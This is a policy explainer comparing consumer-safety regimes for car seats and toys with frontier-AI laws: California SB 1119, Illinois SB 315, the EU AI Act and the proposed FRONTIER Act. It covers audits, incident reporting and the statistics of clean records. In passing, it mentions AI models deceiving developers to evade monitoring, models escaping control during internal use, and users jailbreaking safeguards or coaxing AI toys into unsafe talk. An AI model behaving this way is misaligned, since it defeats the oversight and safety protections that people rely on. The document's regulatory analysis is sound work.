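# Can consumer-safety rules govern frontier AI? Testing, incident reporting and independent audit

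## What are these tools, and why would anyone use them on frontier AI?

Consumer-safety law is meant to keep dangerous products from reaching consumers. It developed around physical goods such as toys and car seats. Legislators have since extended it to online platforms and to companion chatbots, which are AI systems with humanlike responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Much of this law relies on four tools. Pre-release testing checks a product against set criteria before a company may sell or offer it. In a risk assessment, a company documents the harms its product could cause and the measures it takes against them. Incident reporting is a duty, or sometimes only a channel, for telling a regulator or a company about harm or near misses. In an independent audit, an outside party examines whether a company's claims are true and whether it follows its rules.

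Legislators are now writing the same tools into laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US laws define these models by training compute, covering those trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI developers, defines them by performance and includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build one of the best models with less compute than the laws specify, so the model would meet only the paper's definition.

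People turn to toy and car-seat law for frontier AI mostly because the problem looks similar. A company that sells something complicated knows more about its dangers than the buyer does, and it earns money when the sale goes through. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They doubt that publishing more information would close the gap, since many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Product safety regulators have decades of practice with this problem, and child protection is also popular with voters.

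### The car seat

Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children and technology, thinks AI models should be treated like car seats. A new car seat has to go through some testing, Weiss argued in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, and if the child flies out through the window, nobody may use that seat. Common Sense had lobbied California for a bill, AB 1064, whose original version would have required AI developers to put their products through a safety audit. That requirement was dropped in the legislature, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the weaker version in 2025.

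US car-seat law is looser than Weiss describes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, regulates car seats. In *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter to a member of Congress, the agency's chief counsel (Jones, 1987) explained that NHTSA does not follow the European practice of requiring makers to submit a sample to a designated institute for testing before sale. American makers certify their own seats and need not run any tests, as long as they certify with due care. A more recent guide, Indiana University School of Medicine's *NHTSA and Federal Safety Standards*, describes the same self-certification.

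Toys come closer to what Weiss has in mind. They fall under the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for most household goods. CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance* requires an outside laboratory to test nearly all children's products before the maker or importer can certify them. So in the United States, a teddy bear needs outside testing before sale, but a car seat does not. Anyone who wants to regulate AI "like a car seat" should probably say which of these regimes they mean.

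### Standard, test, report, recall

Product-safety law uses these tools in a cycle that starts with a standard. For car seats, that standard is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 213, which dates from the 1970s. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 213a* (2025) describes its central test, in which a child-size dummy, strapped into the seat on a sled, goes through a simulated frontal collision. Instruments record how far the head and knees travel and whether the head and chest stay within set injury limits. The seat passes or fails, and any competent laboratory can repeat the test.

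Children's products then go for testing at laboratories accepted by the CPSC. There are more than 600 worldwide, each accepted for particular rules, so one toy may need tests at several. If the product passes, the maker or importer issues a Children's Product Certificate. A material change to the product requires a new test and a new certificate, and products in continuous production also need periodic tests. The regulator and the customs service can see the certificate, but the CPSC does not require companies to show it to consumers, so the parents who rely on it will probably never read it.

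Car-seat law has no close counterpart to the written risk assessment. The nearest thing is the maker's judgement about what data and test results it needs before it can certify the seat, and the maker can keep that reasoning to itself. Laws on online platforms and AI require the company to write this kind of judgement down. The company typically writes the document before launch and updates it later. A regulator can read it, or the public can read a shortened version.

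Once a product is on the market, the U.S. Code requires its manufacturer, distributor or retailer to "immediately inform the Commission" of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The CPSC interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, though a company that is truly unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, so it covers near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and defects that have not yet caused any event. Most of what companies file stays confidential unless the agency brings a complaint, reaches a settlement or publishes a health or safety finding, or the manufacturer consents to disclosure. Car-seat makers report instead to NHTSA, whose reporting instructions cover claims of death or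 injury, including some deaths abroad in seats similar to those sold in the United States.

CPSC staff assess each report, and many end with no corrective action. In July 2022 a manufacturer reported that some of its combination booster seats did not fully meet Standard No. 213. Weeks later it asked NHTSA to excuse it from notifying owners and providing a remedy, arguing that the fault did not matter for safety. NHTSA refused in February 2023 (NHTSA, 2023). A maker can only notify owners it can identify, so every new seat comes with a postage-paid registration card. CPS Board's *FMVSS 213 Updates* (2025) lists a phone-number field among the recent additions to the card.

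In a speech to toy makers, Peter A. Feldman, acting chairman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission, reported a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025, covering 26 million products (Feldman, 2026). These figures are evidence of activity more than of safety, since a record year for recalls is also a year in which many dangerous products had already reached homes. Feldman also said the agency was revoking the accreditation of Chinese laboratories that had issued falsified test reports, which shows that outside testers need oversight too.

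### What an audit adds

NHTSA does check some seats itself, through a contract with Calspan, a commercial laboratory that runs compliance tests under Standard No. 213. But these tests examine the seat and not the company that makes it, and that limitation mattered for side-impact crashes.

The House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy (2020) estimated that these crashes accounted for about a quarter of vehicle-collision deaths among children under 15 in 2018. For years there was no federal side-impact test, so companies wrote their own. ProPublica's *Evenflo, Maker of the Big Kid Booster Seat, Put Profits Over Child Safety* found that seats from Evenflo, a large maker, could fail the company's own test only if the dummy ended up on the floor or the booster broke into pieces. According to the House Oversight Committee (2020), NHTSA later told congressional staff that testing whether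 the dummy stays in the seat is not an adequate safety test. The committee also found that a second company, Graco, used the same criterion.

No shopper could have discovered this from the product, and a frontal compliance test would not have revealed it either. ProPublica's reporters worked from several years of test videos and thousands of pages of sworn depositions, most of which court secrecy orders had kept from the public. Audits are meant to provide that kind of access routinely, without a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They want thorough reviews at intervals, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and continuous monitoring in between.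 The auditor would produce a report with a stated level of assurance. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would read the full report, while everyone else could get a summary or redacted version.

The side-impact standard also shows how slowly a rule can arrive, even for a 30-mile-an-hour collision that engineers understand well and can stage as often as they like. Congress ordered NHTSA to begin work on the rule in 2012. The agency proposed one in 2014 and finished it in 2022. CBS News' *After missing its own deadline, NHTSA announces side-impact crash-test standard* reports that the final rule followed a series of press reports, a House investigation and a letter from the attorneys general of 17 states and the District of Columbia. Makers had until June 2025 to comply, but after a group of them complained of short supply and scarce laboratory time, NHTSA proposed moving the date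 to December 2026.

### Two kinds of harm

Consumer harm is injury or loss to a product's users, usually spread over many separate cases. For example, Transformer reports that parents have sued chatbot companies over children who died by suicide or harmed themselves after conversations with the chatbots. Each case has a victim and a record of what the product did.

US state laws define catastrophic risk more narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. An example would be a model helping a small group through the hard steps of making a biological weapon, which the group then uses to kill several hundred people in a single attack. Most of the victims might never have used the model. Because the definition covers foreseeable risk, a company's duties can begin well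 before such an incident happens.

Weiss thinks that testing in the style of red-teaming, where people deliberately try to make a system do something harmful, could catch both a model's usefulness for weapons and its effects on children. Brundage and colleagues likewise include addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm in the scope of a frontier audit, along with cyberattacks and the theft of models. The same auditor could look at both kinds of risk, but the same test would not necessarily find both. A tester can see within an hour that a toy talks about sex, while judging whether a model gives real help with a pathogen takes specialists, who may disagree.

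### Four things "transfer" can mean

In this field, "transfer" refers to using a regulatory tool built for one kind of harm to govern another, but people mean quite different things by it.

A legislature could easily copy the duty to report a defect that might create a substantial hazard, replacing "product" with "model", but it would be harder to decide what counts as a defect in a model. A booster seat that breaks in a crash has plainly failed, whereas a model that accurately answers a question about nerve agents has, in one sense, worked as designed.

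Another option is to extend an existing regulator's work to AI, and AI toys have become a test of this. *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025) describes a $99 teddy bear called Kumma, made by the Singapore company FoloToy and running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Testers from a consumer group, the US PIRG Education Fund, got it to say where to find potentially dangerous objects and to hold sexually explicit conversations. OpenAI suspended FoloToy, which withdrew the bear but put it back on sale before the end of the same month, after what it called a rigorous review. In January 2026 three senators wrote to the CPSC asking it to protect children from such products (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*). The following month Feldman told toy makers that the agency's mission had always concerned physical injury,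 and that it was neither equipped nor authorised to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm. *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (Common Dreams) reports that testers were finding similar problems by the next holiday season. They could coax one toy panda into helping a child look for a gun and the key to its lockbox.

Using an existing regulator means relying on it in its current condition. The CPSC regained a quorum of commissioners only in September 2026, according to its announcement *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports that former staff fear more than a year of cuts has left the agency weaker than ever.

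Borrowing a design principle from toy safety does not require a toy agency or the wording of a toy statute. One such principle is that a material change to a toy voids its old test result. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that audit findings should lapse once the assumptions behind them stop being true, which for an AI system can happen within days or weeks. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, told Transformer that lawmakers must choose between regulating harms and regulating the process that leads to them. She prefers safety by design, a process rule, because it can cover risks that nobody has thought of yet.

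Finally, a regulator or a court can apply an existing general law to new facts, without new legislation. Feldman did this in the same speech by reminding companies that the ordinary duty to report applies if they receive reports of harm from AI toys. The parents' lawsuits against chatbot companies also rely on existing law. This is the fastest kind of transfer, but it is limited to what the existing law covers.

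Evidence for one of these only partly supports the others. A good track record for defect reporting at the CPSC would be some reason to want incident reports from AI developers, but a much weaker reason to send them to the CPSC.

Success at reducing frequent, visible harms does not settle whether a safety tool also reduces rare, severe ones. Booster seats cut the risk of nonfatal injury among children aged 4 to 8 by 45% compared with seat belts alone, according to an American Academy of Pediatrics figure cited in WSOC-TV's *California children must soon fulfill new rules before riding in a car*. Researchers can measure this because children ride in cars every day and some of those cars crash. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for a catastrophe that has not happened.

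## How much of this has already been written into law?

Much of this has already been written into law. By December 2026 California had passed legislation requiring risk assessments and independent audits for companion chatbots, Illinois had passed legislation requiring audits and incident reports for frontier developers, and the European Union's duties on general-purpose models had applied for more than a year. Most of the American deadlines fall between 2027 and 2029, and no audit is due in California or Illinois before 2028, so these laws have produced very little evidence so far.

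California's SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, covers companion chatbots that children can use. Governor Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, according to the enacted text in *SB 1119* (2026) on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its duties start on July 1, according to a law-firm summary in the National Law Review. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers companies that train frontier models. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported its signing in July 2026, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and called it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

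### The two laws compared

| | California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Companion chatbots offered to Californians; most duties apply only where children may use them | Companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning |
| Harm | To a child, from using the chatbot: foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive invasion of privacy, illegal discrimination | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
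| Trigger | Release of a new or substantially modified chatbot | The developer's size, for the safety framework and audit; release of a new or substantially modified model, for the transparency report |
| Risk assessment | Before release, for each type of harm, with measures that reasonably mitigate the risks identified | Summaries at release; a summary of risks from internal use to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
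| First audit | By January 1, 2029, or before the chatbot's first public release if that is later | From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer qualifies if that is later |
| Later audits | Every two years, and before any substantial modification that raises the risk to children | Every year |
| Who sees the report | The Attorney General gets a summary, and a redacted report on request "for cause"; the public gets a high-level summary | The public, the Attorney General and the state emergency agency all get a redacted report |
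| Incidents | A channel for outsiders to report to the operator; no duty on the operator to report to the state | Report to the state within 72 hours; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Revenue threshold | None for most duties; until 2032, only operators with at least $500 million a year need audits | Over $500 million a year for the framework and audit; none for incident reports |
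| Penalties | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one; families can sue over some violations | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; only the Attorney General can sue |

The laws differ most in who writes the rules that the auditor will check. California's legislature wrote many of them itself. By default, a child's use must be limited to one hour per session and two hours per day, push notifications must be off, and the chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation into the next (with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over). Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be sentient or discouraging the child from taking breaks. Checking some of these rules requires judgement, but an auditor can test the one-hour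 limit by timing a session on a child's account.

Illinois requires a developer to publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it handles ten topics, such as how it decides that a model is dangerously capable, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer sets the thresholds itself and must then comply with its own framework. An auditor reports whether it has "substantially complied" with the framework and the other requirements in that section of the law. A company with a strict framework could therefore fail an audit that a company with a lax one would pass.

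This is uncomfortably similar to the side-impact tests Evenflo designed for its own booster seats. The framework is public, though, which is an improvement because outsiders can at least see when a threshold is weak. Illinois legislators also had no equivalent of the car-seat sled test to require instead.

Their rules on risk assessment differ in a similar way. Adam's Law requires an operator to evaluate every covered harm, cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and explain why if it relied on public benchmarks alone. The operator must then act on the risks it identifies. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, but it must publish a child safety policy that describes its protections in general terms. Illinois leaves more of the method to the developer but requires it to publish summaries of the results, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

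Illinois also covers frontier models before release, a stage that consumer law mostly ignores. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, presumably because a model could be stolen or evade its developer's control while it is still inside the company. Adam's Law can reasonably start at release, since a chatbot can't harm children before they can use it.

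California's fines could be far larger than those in Illinois. A negligent violation affecting 200 children could cost an operator in California $1 million, the most Illinois can impose for a first violation of any severity. A popular chatbot could easily affect far more than 200 children, although courts would have to decide which children a missing audit had "affected". For the smallest company that must have an audit in Illinois, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Illinois also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but the Act's civil penalty for failing to do so applies only to large developers.

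### Reporting a death

When an operator learns that a child has died because of conversations with its chatbot, Adam's Law requires it to notify a parent, if it can and has not already done so, and to preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. It does not have to tell the state. The operator must run a channel for outsiders to report incidents to it, and the Attorney General must open another for consumer complaints by January 2028, but both depend on someone outside the company knowing what happened.

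Frontier developers, by contrast, must report to the state. Illinois requires them to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. There are four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
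- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can be a near miss. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally fit any of the four, so the operator would probably not have to report it to either state.

It is odd that California's consumer law doesn't require companies to report incidents to a regulator, since the frontier law does and toy companies already have to report dangerous defects to the CPSC. There are arguments for California's choice. It is often hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a suicide, the records are very private, and preserved conversations will help families who sue. But a lawsuit concerns one family's case, and a regulator that never receives reports can't see when twenty families have had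 the same problem.

### Where the audit wording came from

Parts of the two audit clauses are almost identical. Both laws forbid a company to "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results" of the audit. Both let it impose "restrictions on note taking" and require the auditor to review materials on its premises. Both require it to keep the unredacted report for as long as the product is deployed plus five years. (Adam's Law contains two alternative versions of its audit section, and only one has the rule on payment.)

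Similarity alone does not prove copying, since drafters in different states may use the same template or take advice from the same groups. Older texts help narrow the possible explanations. The earliest here is the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The next is an early print of New York's frontier bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, from the New York State Senate, and the most recent is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

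| Text | Lead auditor signs | Report kept "plus five years" | No pay tied to results | On-premise review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| RAISE Act, early print (2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026, bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adam's Law, longer version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adam's Law, shorter version | No | Yes | No | Yes |

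Both versions of Adam's Law also contain a grammatical slip, which is better evidence of copying than a shared idea. Under SB 1047, auditors were to assess the senior staff "responsible for ensuring compliance by the developer, its employees, and its contractors". In Adam's Law, the staff are "responsible for those controls by the operator, its employees, and its contractors", which barely parses because "compliance by" has become "controls by". Most likely, somebody replaced the nouns in an inherited sentence and left the ending alone. The Illinois text has a similar leftover, "such implementation", although the clause hasn't mentioned any implementation before that point.

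An early version of New York's RAISE Act repeated much of the audit clause in California's SB 1047 nearly word for word. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The wording on record retention stayed in the bill. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary of the bill as passed, lists a duty to keep test records for as long as the model is deployed plus five years.

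California's legislators seem to have missed the change. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was considering SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. Its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), described third-party audits as arguably the most significant difference between SB 53 and the RAISE Act that New York had just passed, but it linked to the early print of the RAISE Act. The committee also relied on an expert working group, which Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047 and which had called for third-party risk assessment. It amended SB 53 to require yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 so that an auditing industry would have time to grow.

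That amendment did not last either. According to the committee's later analysis of SB 53, the requirement was removed as one of the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The revenue threshold for a large developer also rose from $100 million to $500 million.

SB 53, which does not require an audit, became law on September 29, 2025, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). It has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish frameworks, and developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Another bill in the New York State Senate would add yearly third-party verification to the act.

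The older half of the audit clause appeared in frontier bills two years before Adam's Law, so the borrowing probably went from frontier law to child-safety law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan could have been the link, since she chaired the committee that added audits to SB 53 and co-authored SB 1119 a year later. Common Sense Media, which also supported SB 53, is another possible link.

Child-safety campaigners already had the idea of an audit in 2025, when the original AB 1064 included one, so they may have borrowed only the wording. The rules on payment and on-premise review appear in neither of the older bills. SB 315 and SB 1119 moved through their legislatures in the same year, and their final texts do not show which had those rules first, or whether both took them from somewhere else.

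The audit requirement has survived from earlier bills, but regulators can now see less of what audits find, which matters more than the changes in wording. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General read the whole audit report on request. An early version of New York's bill would have allowed redactions only where federal law required them. In Illinois, even the copy that officials can request may have redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In California, the Attorney General must now have cause to request the report, and the operator can then redact trade secrets and private information.

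### Has AB 1405 taken effect?

The audit section of Adam's Law has two versions, and it is not yet settled which will apply. If AB 1405, a companion California law on AI auditors, takes effect by January 1, 2027, the shorter version will apply; otherwise the longer one will. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026, one day before Adam's Law. Most California laws take effect on the following January 1, and if AB 1405 does too, it will meet the deadline on the last possible day.

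The shorter version would then apply. It doesn't ban tying an auditor's pay to the results, require the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury, or require auditors to disclose their conflicts of interest. The drafters presumably expected AB 1405 to fill these gaps, and it partly does. The legislature's digest of AB 1405 describes a public registry of AI auditors and a ban on auditing a company in which the auditor has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. It also describes a way to report misconduct, which can lead to removal from the registry. The digest mentions no specific rule on pay that depends on results, though the ban on interests that impair independence might well cover it.

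AB 1405 became weaker before it passed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. According to the final digest, the bill bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could accept one as soon as their work on it ends.

California's ban on unregistered auditors begins on January 1, 2029, the same day existing chatbots' first child safety audits are due. An operator that wants to meet that deadline will have its audit done in 2028, before California requires auditors to register. Adam's Law will still require an "independent third-party auditor", but the shorter version has little detail on what independence means.

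Richard Ramos reported in September 2026 that Newsom had signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law. The governor's office called the two bills the nation's first standards for independent AI audits.

### Could one audit serve both laws?

Under Adam's Law, an independent audit performed under another law may count if its scope is "substantially similar". A risk assessment written for another law may also count if both its scope and its effect are substantially similar. A company that trains frontier models and also offers a companion chatbot to children might therefore hope to use its Illinois audit in California.

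As the laws stand, an Illinois audit probably would not meet California's audit requirement. The Illinois audit examines whether the developer has followed its framework and the related duties on catastrophic risk. It does not require the auditor to check session limits, parental controls or what the chatbot tells a 13-year-old about eating disorders. Both audits look at internal controls, such as which senior people are responsible and how much authority they have, but that is a small part of the California audit. A California audit would not meet the Illinois requirement either, because Illinois accepts compliance with other rules only if they are federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that its emergency agency has designated as equivalent.

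A company could still hire one firm to do both jobs, with a wider scope than either law requires, much as Brundage and colleagues propose. This would avoid some repeated work, particularly on management and record-keeping. But the firm would need child-development specialists as well as people who understand frontier models, and few firms are likely to have both.

Illinois requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report, while California requires only a high-level summary and keeps any report sent to the Attorney General confidential. A combined report could therefore make a company publish child-safety findings that California would have let it keep private, so most companies would probably ask for two reports. Whether either audit would find real faults depends on the auditor's access and incentives, which a later section covers.

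### Bills that cover both risks

Some legislators tried to address both kinds of harm in one law. Utah's HB 286 and Illinois's SB 3261 would each have required large frontier developers to publish a public safety plan covering catastrophic risks and a child protection plan. This approach is appealing because the same company, and often the same model, creates both problems, and one agency could read both plans.

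Neither bill has become law. Utah's legislature ended its 2026 session without passing HB 286. Illinois enacted SB 315 instead of SB 3261, and none of SB 315's duties on frontier developers concern children. For now, the American states that regulate both risks do so in separate statutes, which are coordinated only where legislators have included a rule like California's on similar audits.

### The European Union started from product safety

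The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the clearest example of consumer-safety rules being extended to AI. The European Commission based its 2021 proposal on the product-safety system the EU already used for goods such as toys, lifts and machinery. Under that system, a manufacturer shows that its product meets essential requirements, often by following a technical standard, and an outside body must check some products. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product, and national authorities monitor the market for dangerous goods. The Act applies the same steps to "high-risk" AI systems, including some that serve as safety components in toys and other regulated products.

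General-purpose models do not fit this scheme well because, unlike toys, they have no intended use that a standard can describe. The same model can write lullabies and malware. The EU's legislators added a separate chapter for these models during negotiations, after ChatGPT was released. The chapter presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which is a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate the systemic risks; secure the models; and report serious incidents.

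The chapter keeps product law's requirements for testing, assessment and reporting but leaves out the CE mark and the compulsory check by an outside body. It contains no general duty to hire an independent auditor, although the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Illinois goes further than Europe on audits, but its incident rules are narrower than those of the European Act, which counts an incident as serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a single person's death.

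These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The FRONTIER Act and licensed verifiers

The most ambitious American proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is still a bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. It would create two layers of outside checks, depending on the developer's size.

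The bill would require a yearly compliance audit of large frontier developers, in wording close to that of Illinois. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, both over three years. This definition covers a laboratory that spends heavily before it earns much, which a $500 million revenue test could miss.

Very large developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. These organisations would be private bodies licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would have to judge whether the company's framework and other safeguards are good enough, whereas a compliance auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. This would address the problem of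 lax frameworks in the Illinois design.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it will use. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. Its work would cover internal use as well as released models. The developer could impose only narrowly tailored security rules, and the verifier would have to disclose any material limit on its access.

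The licence is also meant to keep verifiers honest. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This would give the verifier a strong reason to record problems, which an auditor who depends on repeat business may lack.

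The bill's standard is hard to apply. It treats risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. If a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody knows how to measure the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten. That disagreement may determine whether the model passes.

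The bill also requires broader incident reporting than Illinois does. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, even if nobody was hurt, so the rule would cover many more near misses. Each violation could cost up to $1 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

The House referred the bill to committee on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending there in September. If Congress passed it, Illinois's emergency agency could designate it as an equivalent federal law, as long as its incident reporting and audit requirements were at least as strict as the state's. A frontier developer could then comply with Illinois law by following the federal rules. Adam's Law would be unaffected unless the federal audit were expanded to cover children.

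## What changes when the harm is rare and catastrophic?

Consumer-safety tools work best when the harm happens often enough to count, its victims complain, the product stays the same after testing, a regulator can step in at the point of sale, and the seller can recall the product. Car seats and toys come close to meeting all five conditions. Frontier models barely meet the first and only partly meet the others.

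### The five conditions

Car crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people and caused 2.3 million reported injuries in 2013, according to *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report on automated vehicles for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. By contrast, regulators have few or no past cases of catastrophic AI harm to count. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar who has written about "algorithmic black swans", warns that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. A regulator used to working from injury reports could easily take a lack of reports as evidence of safety.

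Complaints depend on victims knowing what hurt them. A parent whose child falls out of a booster seat knows who made the seat, but people harmed in a biological attack might never learn that a model had helped to plan it. Victims who weren't customers also could not have taken their business elsewhere, and the attacker, who was the customer, would have no reason to complain. Kolt argues that AI companies are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms their systems cause, so they have too little reason to install safeguards.

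Attackers also change what a test has to cover. The regulators who wrote the car-seat standard could assume that parents want the seat to work, even if some fit it badly. A frontier developer has to plan for users who will try thousands of phrasings to get past the model's safeguards, then share the one that works. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for governing these models, lists three problems peculiar to them: misuse is difficult to prevent, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and models can spread quickly.

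Unexpected capabilities undermine the assumption that a product stays as it was when tested. A car seat sold in June behaves like the one the laboratory crashed in January, but a model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights, because users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant information about a model's capabilities emerges after release. Adam's Law and the Illinois act both tie some duties to a "substantially modified" product, but finding a better way to prompt a model doesn't modify it.

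Rules that apply at the point of sale come too late for some frontier risks. An unsold teddy bear in a warehouse poses little danger, but a model can be dangerous during training or internal use. Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise even if no outsider ever uses the model.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can recall it from every user almost at once, which no car-seat maker can do. But if the developer has published the weights, or a thief has taken them, anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy, and there is no register of who has one. Recalls also protect people only because the first few injuries reveal the danger before more people are hurt, and when the harm is catastrophic, the regulator needs to prevent the first case too.

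AI evaluators also have to keep some of their evidence secret, which toy regulators seldom have to do. The CPSC can tell every parent which part of a toy comes loose, but an evaluator who finds that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent can't publish the conversation, because attackers would read it too. Outsiders then have to trust a summary, and the redactions can keep them from telling whether the evaluation was careful or careless.

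### What a clean record can show

If no disasters have happened, a developer might cite that record as evidence of safety. Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how strong that evidence is.

Suppose a model has the same probability p of causing harm in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record this long would turn up only 5% of the time:

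(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If 300 patients took a drug and none had liver failure, the upper bound on the rate is 1 in 100, though the true rate might be zero. The article notes that the rule can therefore make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The bound is the highest rate the trial can't rule out, not an estimate of the risk.

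If testers hold 30,000 conversations with a chatbot and none causes harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would still cause no harm in all 30,000 conversations about one time in twenty. This result might be reassuring for a small product, but for a service that handles 10 million conversations a day, it is compatible with up to 1,000 harmful ones daily. If a single conversation could contribute to a catastrophe, a rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too high.

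The result also depends on whether the testers could recognise harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thorough the detection methods were. A tester with no training in chemistry could mark a conversation as harmless when a weapons specialist would find it alarming.

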